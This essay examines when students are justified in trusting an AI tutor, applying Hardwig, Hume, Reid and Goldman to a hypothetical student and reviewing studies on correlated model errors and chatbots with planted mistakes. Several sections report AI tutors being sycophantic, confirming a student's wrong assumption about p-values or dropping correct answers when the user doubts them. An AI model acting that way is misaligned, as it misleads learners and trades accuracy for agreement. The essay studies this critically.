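# When students and teachers are justified in relying on an AI tutor

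## What it means to defer to an AI tutor

An AI tutor is a computer system that explains a subject to a learner, asks her questions about it or gives feedback on her work. Most now run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Whether a learner may believe the replies is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and the grounds of belief. Philosophers have long asked the same question about witnesses, teachers and experts. They use *deference* to mean believing something because a source says it, without deciding the matter on one's own reasons. A belief has *epistemic justification* when the believer's grounds for it are good enough, judged by the aim of believing what is true.

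Ruth, a hypothetical student, is in the third week of her first course on electric circuits. She reads in her textbook that she should pick one point in a circuit as the "reference node" and measure every voltage from there. She asks her university's AI tutor whether choosing a different point would change the currents. The reply is that it would not, because the reference node is only a zero mark. Moving it shifts all the voltage readings by the same amount and leaves the currents unchanged.

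The reply is correct, but Ruth cannot tell. She could check it by working through a circuit twice with different reference nodes, but she is still learning the method, so if the currents came out different, she would have more reason to suspect her own arithmetic than the tutor. She would have found a yes just as plausible if the explanation had been equally smooth. Philosophers call someone like her a *novice*, meaning a person who knows too little about a subject to judge an expert's claims in it directly.

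Is the tutor reliable, meaning that its answers to such questions are mostly right? Does Ruth have good reason to think so? Does relying on it help her learn about circuits? The answers to these three questions can differ. The tutor may be excellent without Ruth knowing it. She may have good reasons for her confidence, such as her lecturer's test of the system last year, even though an update has since made it worse. And even if the tutor is right and her reasons are good, she may end the evening understanding circuits no better than before.

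### Depending on what others know

Ruth's position is less unusual than it looks. The philosopher John Hardwig opens *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) by listing things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor. He asks us to suppose that A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to think A does. Hardwig holds that B then has good reasons to believe the claim too, even if B has never made the inquiry, lacks the ability to make it, cannot assess A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. He argues that denying this would imply that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members' beliefs become.

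Experts depend on others in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, on the production of short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then analysed it. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own article. Someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred, so Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. (A strong position in this area, *pre-emption*, is that an authority's word should replace one's own reasons on the question.)

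Other philosophers have disputed Hardwig's claim that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what she is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that thesis but still holds that we depend on experts. The dispute makes little difference to Ruth, since on either view her grounds for believing a claim are only as good as her grounds for trusting its source.

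An AI tutor fits Hardwig's scheme awkwardly in another way. He says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who possesses the evidence, and that B needs reason to believe that A has conducted the inquiry. A language model has not investigated circuits as a physicist has. It has learned from text, much of it written by people who have investigated them. We could trace the chain through the model to those people, in which case Ruth needs reason to think that its output conveys their findings accurately. Or we could set aside the model's reasons and ask only how often its output is right. Both approaches depend on how reliable the tutor is and what Ruth knows about its reliability.

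### Evidence first, or belief by default

Two old answers to the question of how much she must know go back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers David Hume and Thomas Reid. Both concern *testimony*, which is a person's statement that a hearer takes as a reason to believe what was said.

Hume argues in *Of Miracles* that we believe witnesses only because experience has shown us that facts usually match reports. He thinks we would have no confidence in testimony if we had not found that people have fairly good memories, tend to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught in a falsehood. In the modern version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. She must also have no standing reason to think the claim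 false.

Reid keeps only that last condition. The hearer has a right to believe what people tell her unless something counts against it, much as she may believe her eyes unless something counts against them. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) illustrates the difference with two cases. In one, a friend with a long record of truthfulness tells you the main road is closed. In the other, you hear this from a new neighbour you have never met. Both philosophers would let you believe the friend, but only Reid would clearly let you believe the neighbour.

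Both views have problems. If Hume is right, it is hard to see how a three-year-old could be justified in believing her parents, or a traveller in believing a stranger who gives directions to the hotel. Reid's view seems to justify gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example in which someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens. It contains a claim, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the claim, but surely ought not to believe it.

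On her first day with the tutor, Ruth is in the position of the man with the new neighbour, and perhaps close to that of the person with the notebook. On Hume's view, she is not yet justified in believing the reply about reference nodes. Her long experience of human speakers does not carry over, because it taught her about human memory, honesty and shame. She can start to build a record by asking the tutor things she already knows or can look up, though this will only cover easy questions, which are not the ones she needs help with. Her lecturer's recommendation can also help, provided it is based on someone having checked the tutor's answers and not just on good things the lecturer has heard.

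Reid's view is less demanding. Ruth may believe the reply at once unless, say, it conflicts with her textbook or she has caught the tutor in a mistake on the same topic. But Reid's reasons for this default don't fit her case well. He thought people were naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe others, with some sense of when not to believe them. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes children as starting with an unlimited willingness to believe and learning to resist it as they grow up, though they don't all necessarily learn the same warning signs. Hume lists several such signs, including a witness's interest in the matter, a hesitant manner and excessive vehemence. Ruth learned her warning signs from people, but a language model may give wrong answers in the same even prose as right ones.

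One compromise between the two classic views of testimony requires that the speaker actually be reliable, but the hearer needs only enough reason for her belief not to be irrational. That seems a fair standard for a beginner, and it makes explicit that part of her justification depends on the quality of the tutor. DuVall is stricter about AI, arguing that language models can pass as credible experts in limited circumstances but fail as ordinary testifiers on both classic views, so immediate and automatic trust in them is unjustified.

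### Whether a machine can testify

Hume and Reid wrote about people telling one another things, and several philosophers deny that a machine can tell anyone anything. On most accounts, testifying requires an intention to communicate, as Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, and present AI systems probably have no intentions.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach the same conclusion by an argument about responsibility. They start from the American philosopher Robert Brandom's view that anyone who asserts a claim takes on a commitment to defend it, accept what follows from it and act accordingly. On this view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a toy and flee, has not really asserted it. Only someone whom others can hold to account can take on such a commitment. Nobody can hold a machine to account,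 so it makes no assertions and its output is not testimony. Sparrow and Flenady compare this output to the squawk of a parrot trained to produce "That is red" in front of red things. The squawk may be very reliable, but then the parrot is working as a measuring instrument. A human has to vouch for such output before it can count as a justification.

The natural reply is that people learn a great deal from measuring instruments. A thermometer has no intentions and takes no responsibility for its reading, yet people are justified in believing it. Sparrow and Flenady grant much of this. In *Bullshit universities* (2025), their paper on AI in higher education, they compare AI output with the wet umbrellas of people coming indoors, which show that it is raining though nobody has said so. If an AI has only ever reported rain when it was raining, its report is evidence of rain. This seems slightly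 at odds with the statement in *The Testimony Gap* that machine "assertions" in themselves give no reason for belief. The two are consistent if the justification comes from the record of reliability and the person who has observed it, rather than from the words on the screen alone.

Bell notes that some philosophers reject the premises and attribute mental states even to current AI systems. To avoid this dispute, Bell proposes modelling an AI as if it were a human testifier when the comparison helps answer a question, without claiming that it is one.

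Hume treats human testimony as one more regularity to learn from experience, so for him it hardly matters whether Ruth's tutor is a speaker or a gauge. It matters a great deal for Reid, because he gives us a default right to believe speakers, and nobody has that right with an unfamiliar gauge. If Sparrow and Flenady are right, a first-time user lacks this default right and needs evidence that the tutor is reliable. A thermometer's record is a good guide to its next reading because it measures only one quantity, but a tutor takes questions about anything, so a fine record in algebra may be a poor guide to its answers on circuits.

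In practice, an AI tutor also differs from a textbook in who can be held responsible for its errors. When a textbook is wrong, readers can blame its author, who chose the words, but the designers of an AI tutor may never see the sentences it produces, as Sparrow and Flenady observe. The university that supplies the tutor, or the lecturer who recommends it, therefore has to vouch for it. Sparrow and Flenady think it may be enough that someone whose peers respect her judgement, not necessarily an engineer, has watched the system over time and found it reliable. They also think it can be unjust to blame people for machine output they had no means of checking, and a lecturer with 300 students and a new chatbot could easily be in that position.

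### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust* is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one expects good things from them. *Reliance* is the behaviour of adopting a source's answer or acting on it, whatever the learner feels about the source.

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found that students thought better of human teaching assistants than of AI but went to AI more often. They interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each and had them compare pairs of explanations about electronics, one from a human source and one from an AI. Some explanations contained deliberate errors, such as the claim that the choice of reference node changes the current, and the researchers hid, showed or swapped the source labels at different stages. The students feared looking stupid or being a nuisance if they went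 to a teaching assistant. They expected AI to make things up but used it anyway because it was private and always available. One student explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

We cannot tell from eight volunteers how common this is, and their descriptions of their own habits may not match what they actually did. But the mechanism is plausible. If students turn to a tutor because it is available at any hour and does not judge them, then making it more accurate, or clearer about its uncertainty, may change their opinion of it without changing their behaviour.

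*Over-reliance* is accepting a source's wrong answers, and *under-reliance* is rejecting its right ones. Pal and colleagues describe over-reliance as accepting output without verifying it. That is a reasonable description of a bad habit, but it includes students who skip the check and happen to get a right answer. Accepted errors are also easier to count than skipped checks.

To avoid both, a learner needs some idea of how likely each answer is to be right. Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence," adding that a hundred observations against fifty leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one make us fairly sure. Those ratios correspond to success rates of about 67% and 99%. A source is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

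Suppose that Ruth's tutor shows a percentage beside every answer, and that she asks it 100 questions in a term. The numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Right answers Ruth accepts | Wrong answers Ruth accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 57 | 3 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 14 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 83 | 72 | 10 |

This tutor is perfectly calibrated. Ruth's reliance is roughly calibrated too, since she accepts an answer more readily the more often answers of that kind are right. She accepts all the answers marked 95%, two-thirds of those marked 70%, and a fifth of those marked 50%. She still accepts 10 of the 17 wrong answers and rejects 11 of the 83 right ones, because she can't tell which answers with the same percentage are wrong. Calibration by itself isn't very useful. A tutor that showed 83% beside every answer would be just as well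 calibrated over the term, but Ruth couldn't use the percentage to decide which answers to accept.

### Knowing and understanding

Suppose Ruth has good grounds for accepting the reply about reference nodes, and the reply is true. Many philosophers would say that she knows it. Hardwig shows how little a person may understand of what they accept in this way. A leading physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He checks the physicist's credentials and finds them unsurpassed, but he has no idea what a quark is. Does he know that quarks are fundamental particles? Hardwig lets the reader conclude either that people can know things they have no evidence for and may not even understand, or that the knower in such cases is the community and no single member of it.

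*Understanding* is grasping why something is so and how it connects with other things. Ruth understands the reply when she sees that a current depends on the difference between two voltages, so 5 volts and 3 volts drive the same current through a resistor as 105 and 103. She can then work out the next circuit herself. If she has only the sentence "the currents do not change", she can repeat it in an exam but do little else.

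Hardwig argues for deference on the grounds that life is short and talent is limited. His argument suits a patient relying on a cardiologist very well, but a student less so. "I can and do choose where to establish my intellectual autonomy," he writes, and a student who enrols in a course on circuits has chosen to establish hers there. She will still have to take many things on authority, such as the values of constants or results whose proofs belong to a later course. But if she takes everything on authority, she won't gain the autonomy she enrolled for, however reliable the source.

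Sparrow and Flenady go further and argue that learning facts depends on learning skills, such as how to read a text in the discipline, build an argument and meet an objection. People acquire skills through practice and feedback from others who already have them. The two philosophers concede that language models give surprisingly good advice on a piece of writing, but they expect students who lean on AI to end up without the skills they would need to check it. Their argument rests on what a skill is rather than on measured results, so experiments are still needed to find out how often this happens. Ruth's case shows how it could happen. If she relies on the tutor's answer, she doesn't have to work the circuit twice, with two reference nodes, and so she misses practice that would help her catch the tutor's next mistake.

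## Goldman's test for choosing between experts, applied to an AI tutor

In the same term, Ruth takes an introductory statistics course. A paper on the reading list reports a p-value of 0.03 for a new teaching method. She asks the AI tutor whether this means there is a 3% chance that the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the method makes no difference, is true. She phrases the question as something she already believes and only wants confirmed. The tutor answers yes and gives a clear paragraph of explanation. The next morning, her teacher tells her that the tutor's answer is wrong.

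The teacher is right. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed, assuming that the null hypothesis is true. Because it is calculated on that assumption, it doesn't measure how likely the null hypothesis is. Suppose someone tosses each of 1,000 coins many times to test the null hypothesis that the coin is fair, and that 900 of the coins are fair and 100 are bent. About 27 of the fair coins, or 3% of 900, will give a p-value of 0.03 or less by luck. If 60 of the bent coins also do, then 87 coins have such a p-value, and 27 of them, or 31%, are fair. That percentage would be different with a different mix of fair and bent coins.

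A good current model would probably get this textbook question right, and in real life the mistake might well be the teacher's. Ruth would have the same difficulty either way, because both her sources seem to know more than she does, they contradict each other, and she doesn't understand the subject well enough to see which is right.

Ruth faces what Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the novice/two-experts problem, which is whether a novice can be justified in believing one expert over another while she is still a novice. A statistician could test a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with her own, but Ruth has no answers of her own that she trusts. A default right to believe what people tell us, such as the one Reid defends, doesn't help her either because, as Goldman points out, it would cover both claims, and they can't both be true.

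Goldman is partly replying to Hardwig, who thought that a novice's trust in an expert had to be blind. Goldman agrees that the novice lacks the expert's reasons for the claim, but argues that she may still have reasons to think one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He lists five sources of such reasons: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who judge experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He had human experts in mind, and all five work differently when one of the parties is a language model.

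### What a good argument shows

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice can't find out whether it is true, and *exoteric* if she can. Ruth can look at the page to check that the paper reports a p-value of 0.03, so that statement is exoteric for her. It is esoteric for her that a p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis is true, because she can't check that yet. Most of the important steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so a novice can rarely become justified in believing the conclusion just by following the argument.

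Ruth can still watch how the argument goes. If the teacher answers every point in favour of the tutor's reading, and the tutor's replies never address the teacher's points, Goldman thinks Ruth may infer that the teacher probably knows more. He adds, with more hesitation, that quick, smooth replies suggest that someone has met the objections before. He admits that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression.

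Other philosophers think Goldman still concedes too much. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that smooth rebuttals show familiarity with the issue and rhetorical skill, and that we should expect a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert who is not a well-prepared debater. Grundmann, in a later chapter also called *Experts*, considers repairing the test by counting only good objections and correct answers, but then only an expert could apply it.

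Fluency is an even worse sign of knowledge in a language model than in a person. People usually have to study statistics a good deal before they can talk about it without hesitating, so their fluency is at least weak evidence of knowledge, but a language model can be as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is its probability if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the tutor's explanation would have been equally fluent whether it was right or wrong, Ruth should ignore the fluency, because its likelihood ratio is 1.

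Technical vocabulary is also a weak sign of a tutor's competence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models explain statistics, found that models differ much more in how reliably they apply statistical reasoning than in which concepts they mention. So a weak model's explanation may mention the same concepts as a strong model's. How confident the tutor sounds has its own problems as a cue. In an experiment with errors planted in a chatbot's explanations, learners often failed to notice them.

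Ruth might try to stage the debate herself by taking the teacher's objection back to the tutor. The tutor may well give way, but she would learn very little from that if it would also have given way when its answer was correct. *Check My Work?* (2025), a study of language models in a simulated educational setting, cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues in which models abandoned their own correct answers when the user expressed doubt.

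### When agreement counts

The next step is to ask someone else. Suppose Ruth has no idea whether a claim is true, so her odds are 1:1. She asks a source that answers yes to 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A yes is nine times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 9. When the source answers yes, Ruth multiplies her odds by this ratio and gets 9:1, a probability of 90%.

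Now a second source of the same quality also answers yes. Goldman writes out the likelihood ratio for two agreeing sources, X and Y, as a product:

[P(X says yes | true) ÷ P(X says yes | false)] × [P(Y says yes | X says yes, true) ÷ P(Y says yes | X says yes, false)]

If Y works independently, the second bracket is also 9, so the odds become 81:1 and Ruth's belief rises to 98.8%. But if Y copies X, Y will answer yes whenever X does, whether the claim is true or false. Both probabilities in the second bracket are then 1, so their ratio is 1 and Ruth's belief stays at 90%. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers. Even a thousand followers who agree with the guru add no further evidence, although each is as reliable as the guru.

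Even if Y follows X on only 80% of occasions, or 40%, Y's agreement adds nothing if Y is just as likely to follow X into a false belief as into a true one. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". For Y's agreement to count, Y must be at least somewhat more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Y could achieve this by investigating separately, or by listening to X's reasons and testing them against objections that X never considered.

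If Ruth puts her question to a second chatbot, it has probably learned from much of the same text as the first, even if different developers built it. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens on 100 yes-or-no questions when each of two sources gets 90 right.

| How the second source relates to the first | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance that an answer they agree on is right |
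|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | 1 | 18 | 98.8% |
| Shares 6 of the first source's 10 errors | 86 | 6 | 8 | 93.5% |
| Copy | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |

Evidence suggests that the top row is too optimistic for chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models choosing at random would have picked the same wrong option a third of the time. The real models did so substantially more often, and one pair of closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were of similar size. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so a student who consults the two best chatbots may have chosen a pair whose mistakes overlap more than most.

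*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a specialised subject. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose it. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, since a student seldom knows which model is best, and the vote might still beat a model she picked at random. Even so, agreement among 15 chatbots is much weaker evidence than agreement among 15 independent sources.

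Agreement among these models can add no evidence even if none of them copied from another. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett gives the example of millions of people who judge a chicken to be male using the same method, which is 90% reliable and which nobody ever misapplies. They may have discovered the method separately and never met. An onlooker should still be only 90% confident, because once one person had judged the chicken male, the others were certain to do the same. Barnett proposes a general test on which a second opinion adds nothing if one could have predicted it with certainty from the first.

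Ruth can use this test without knowing any statistics. If she asks the same tutor again in a new window, she can more or less predict the answer. The same is true if she asks a differently named app that runs on the same model. If either did give a different answer, she would learn that the first answer was less stable than it looked.

Her teacher's opinion is probably more independent of the tutor's than a second chatbot's would be. *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides some older evidence for this from problems about choosing statistical methods. Models mostly went wrong over whether a method was applicable to the data, while people mostly confused one kind of statistical task with another. The best model scored only 64.83%, and today's are much better, so the pattern of errors may have changed. But two sources that tend to make different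 kinds of mistake are less likely to make the same one. This advantage disappears if the teacher prepared the lesson by asking the same chatbot.

### Followers who choose whom to follow

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle that an opinion wholly dependent on someone else's adds no further evidence. He thinks the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt illustrate his objection with a weather forecaster. Suppose several sensible people believe tomorrow will be cold only because a forecaster predicted it. They know nothing about meteorology, but they know the forecaster's record, so they may be good judges of forecasters even if they are poor forecasters themselves. If so, their deference is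 evidence that the forecaster is reliable, and it gives a newcomer more reason to expect a cold day.

The earlier calculation assumed Ruth knew that her source was right 90% of the time, but in practice she wouldn't know this. Suppose she thinks the source is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. When it says yes, she should be 70% confident in the claim, halfway between 90% and 50%. Then she learns that a classmate has adopted this answer. He knows no more statistics than she does, but he has paid attention to the source's past answers. Suppose he would adopt an answer from a good source 90% of the time and from a useless one 30% of the time. The probability that the source is good then rises from 50% to 75%, and Ruth's confidence in the claim rises from 70% to 80%.

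Coady is right about such cases, but Goldman's formula can handle them. A source that gives a false yes is more likely to be the useless kind, which the classmate is less likely to follow. With these numbers, he follows a true yes 69% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. From Ruth's point of view, he therefore discriminates between true and false answers, if only indirectly, as Goldman requires for an opinion to count.

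Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a student who copies a friend's exam answers after satisfying himself that the friend is good at logic. The student's favourable assessment of the friend is what helps an onlooker, and it would help just as much if the student fell ill and missed the exam. An onlooker who already knew about the assessment would learn nothing more from seeing the copied answer.

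If 30 classmates paste every question into the same tutor and believe whatever it answers, their agreement gives Ruth no further reason to believe its answer about p-values. If one of them stopped using another tutor because she kept catching its mistakes, and has caught hardly any from this one, her reliance on it is some evidence that it is generally reliable. But it gives Ruth no special reason to think the tutor is right about p-values when her teacher disagrees.

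### Credentials for a machine

Goldman's third kind of evidence is appraisal by "meta-experts", people in a position to judge experts. Most of us get this evidence from degrees, professional accreditation and work experience. Ruth's teacher has a degree, and a university has hired her to teach this course. A language model's closest equivalent to a degree is its score on *benchmarks*, sets of test questions that developers and researchers use to compare models.

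Someone with a statistics degree can probably do many things she was never examined on, because people who can pass such exams can usually also explain the basics to a beginner. We can't assume the same of a model that passes them. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that many widely cited reports of near-perfect performance rest on standardised exams, such as those for admission to American universities or for practising law and medicine. Exam questions are carefully worded and don't hint at a wrong answer, unlike Ruth's question, which contained a misconception and invited the tutor to confirm it.

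Some tests come closer to Ruth's situation. For *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to train language models for statistics, human experts reviewed answers to open-ended questions, including some about misinterpretations of p-values. They judged whether the answers were accurate and clear, and whether the models recognised or avoided statistical fallacies. Ruth would learn much more from a good result on a test like that than from a high score on a law exam, provided that the model tested was the one her tutor runs on. She may not know which model that is, and the university may have added instructions or course materials that change its behaviour.

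Levy raises the more general problem that anyone who appeals to meta-experts must then decide which meta-experts to trust. Ruth is no better at judging statisticians who test language models than at judging other statisticians. In practice she will probably rely on her university, which has its own reasons for choosing a tutor and may not have tested it well.

### Interests, biases and the tutor that agrees

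If two people contradict each other and only one of them has a reason to lie, we should trust the other more. Goldman adds that interests can also distort the judgement of sincere people. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. A novice can often find out who paid for a study even if she can't follow its methods.

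An AI tutor has no salary or reputation to protect, and its developer gains nothing when a student misunderstands p-values. But the developer does benefit when students enjoy the tutor and come back. Language models also have a well-known bias toward sycophancy, whatever their developers want. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) defines *sycophancy* as a model's tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. A sycophantic tutor may confirm a student's assumption or repeat her mistake when it should disagree with her.

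*Check My Work?* measured this by varying what a simulated student mentioned when asking a question. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose by as much as 15% when the student mentioned the correct answer and fell by a similar amount when the student mentioned a wrong one. The larger GPT-4.1 switched to the student's suggestion on 6% of all questions. More capable models tended to be less sycophantic. Newer models have replaced both, so we can't tell from these figures how often a tutor would give in today.

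They also come from single questions, whereas students have conversations. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* warns that, over several turns, a student may defer to the tutor's feedback without recognising how much it depends on her own earlier answers. It adds that little empirical research has examined how this develops in real conversations. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) argues in its subtitle that language-model tutors need their own sycophancy benchmarks.

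Sycophancy is a special case of Goldman's problem with followers, in which the student is the guru and the tutor is the follower. Suppose that Ruth's tutor answers as before, except that on half of all leading questions it simply agrees with her. It will now confirm 95% of the true claims she suggests and 55% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio of a yes falls from 9 to about 1.7, so a yes raises her confidence from 50% to only 63%. If the tutor simply agreed on 6% of leading questions, a rate based roughly on the GPT-4.1 figure, a yes would raise her confidence to about 85%, compared with 90% for a tutor that never did this. In both cases a no is as strong evidence as before, because the tutor says no only when it isn't simply agreeing with her.

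This bias is unusual in that a novice can test for it herself. Ruth can start a new conversation and ask what a p-value of 0.03 says about the null hypothesis, without suggesting an answer. Or she can ask two leading questions that suggest opposite answers. If the tutor agrees with both, she can tell without knowing any statistics that at least one answer is wrong, and that its original agreement with her was very weak evidence that she was right. Consistent answers are less conclusive, since a tutor can be consistently wrong, but they do rule out this bias as the explanation for its agreement.

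### Building a track record

Goldman thinks that past success may be a novice's best evidence. But to know that an expert was right in the past, Ruth would seem to need the right answers herself, and then she wouldn't be a novice. Goldman's solution is that whether a statement is esoteric or exoteric depends on a person's position, which can change. In his example, ordinary people in the year 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some way of knowing these things that the rest of us lack.

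Repairs work in the same way. A car owner who can't fix an engine can still tell whether it runs after the mechanic has finished. Goldman stresses that such successes are hard to attribute to luck, because the expert chose one treatment from a huge number of possible ones. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can also trust the people those experts have trained or recommend.

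A language model gives its users plenty of results to look at. Levy says he can easily tell when ChatGPT is working as designed and when it has broken down and produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But a fluent, wrong explanation of p-values doesn't look like a breakdown. Levy's discussion of car mechanics fits this case better. If your new brakes work well, you have evidence that the mechanic can replace brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. If the tutor writes Ruth a short program to analyse her data, she can see that it runs and prints a p-value, but not whether it used the right test. Choosing the test is where the models in Zhu and colleagues' study most often went wrong.

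Conceptual questions are harder still. Grundmann thinks track records are useful mainly in fields that make predictions, and he lists mathematics among those that don't. No future event will show Ruth what a p-value means the way a dark sky shows there is an eclipse. She could go by her marked homework, but her teacher marks it, and the teacher's reliability is also in question. The answers at the back of the textbook are a better standard, though they mostly cover routine exercises.

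Even a perfect record on such exercises would be limited evidence that the tutor is reliable. Suppose Ruth checks 20 of the tutor's answers and all are right. A tutor that got 14% of such questions wrong would still have about a 5% chance of passing this check. So she can be fairly sure that its error rate on textbook exercises is below 14%, but not that it is below 5%. She has also learned little about how it answers leading questions on concepts.

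In this dispute, though, she could create a prediction to test. If the tutor's reading were correct, no more than 3% of the coins with a p-value of 0.03 or less would be fair, whatever the mix of coins. Ruth could decide which simulated coins are bent, have a spreadsheet toss 1,000 of them, and then count. If she finds about 27 fair coins out of 87, the tutor's reading is wrong. The count is exoteric because she can check it without understanding the theory. She would have to calculate the p-values properly, and she might need help with that, preferably not from the tutor. She would also become less of a novice in the process, a possibility that Goldman deliberately sets aside. A juror has no time to become an expert before the verdict, but Ruth is taking the course to learn this.

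Track records can mislead a group even when they are complete and open to everyone. Huang's *Track Records* simulates a community of scientists trying to estimate how biased a coin is. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and can see how accurate everyone's past predictions were. In one version they form their beliefs from their own tosses alone, while in the other they also give some weight to the opinions of those with the best records. The second community ended up with less accurate beliefs, and a scientist's standing in it was a worse guide to who was accurate. Huang attributes this to everyone settling too early on the opinions of a few people. The model is about researchers who influence one another, not students with a tutor, but something similar could happen in a university where lecturers, teaching assistants and students all turned to whichever chatbot had the best record.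 Their agreement would look like confirmation from many sources but would be little stronger as evidence than a single source.

### Whether the cues can justify trust

Goldman concludes that the position of novices is often daunting but not hopeless. Levy is more pessimistic. He agrees that people use Goldman's five kinds of evidence and can gain knowledge by doing so, but he denies that the evidence can provide a foundation for trust. A novice would need to know how much scientists in a field ought to rely on one another to tell whether its experts are suitably independent, and how the funding works to tell whether money has corrupted a study. Levy compares novices who judge such matters to experts who give opinions on fields outside their own, which philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*. Experts who do this are typically unreliable, and he sees no reason to expect novices to do better.

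According to Levy, people in practice extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and then perhaps the book the professor recommends. Someone who trusts different institutions uses the same cues just as conscientiously and ends up believing something else. The cues therefore help people who already trust the right sources, but seldom help those who trust the wrong people or don't know whom to trust. Levy would rather change the environment so that the cues people respond to match reliability more closely.

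Much of this applies to Ruth. When she gives weight to a benchmark, she is trusting the people who wrote it, just as she trusts the university that awarded her teacher's degree when she gives weight to that degree. A language model can also imitate the outward signs of expertise at least as well as the polished climate sceptics Levy has in mind, though it lacks their motives.

But Levy's argument is strongest for long-running public disputes, in which both sides have professors and at least one side may be working to confuse the public. He says of track records that "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". That is a fair point about climate change, where the dispute has continued long after the easy evidence became available. Ruth's dispute began this morning, and she hasn't used any of the easy evidence yet. Statisticians agree about what a p-value is, and nobody is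 trying to hide the definition from her. She also has good reason to trust her textbook and the university that assigned it. If she looks up the definition, asks the tutor again without suggesting an answer, and perhaps simulates some coin tosses and counts the results, she can be justified in siding with her teacher. If the teacher had been wrong, the same steps would probably have shown her that too.

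They would help her much less with a question that her textbook doesn't cover, such as which of two recent methods suits the data for her final-year project. If her supervisor and the tutor disagree, she may have little to go on except the supervisor's training and experience. Those are reasons to favour the supervisor, but only modest ones if the methods are new to him too.

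## A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Ruth found out about the p-value mistake because her teacher contradicted the tutor, but on most evenings nobody does. She might still defend relying on the tutor by saying that she would notice its mistakes, since she has a textbook, a search engine and some common sense. Researchers can test that claim by giving learners a tutor with known mistakes.

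In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in introductory statistics. They placed a chatbot they had built in an online learning site similar to Coursera, where 177 college students and adult learners worked through practice problems and consulted it when they wanted. The researchers planted a specific factual error, relevant to the topic, in some of its replies. A comparison group saw no errors. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News article from Li's university, adds that participants also had an online textbook and search engines, and that every reply had a button for reporting problems. The researchers paid a small bonus for reports, so participants had a hint that there might be errors and a reason to look for them.

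On average, a learner had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Learners who met errors got 25% to 30% of the affected practice problems right, while the comparison group got 60% to 66% on the same problems. Undetected errors also lowered learners' *self-efficacy*, their confidence in their ability to do the work. Perhaps those who did badly after following the chatbot blamed themselves.

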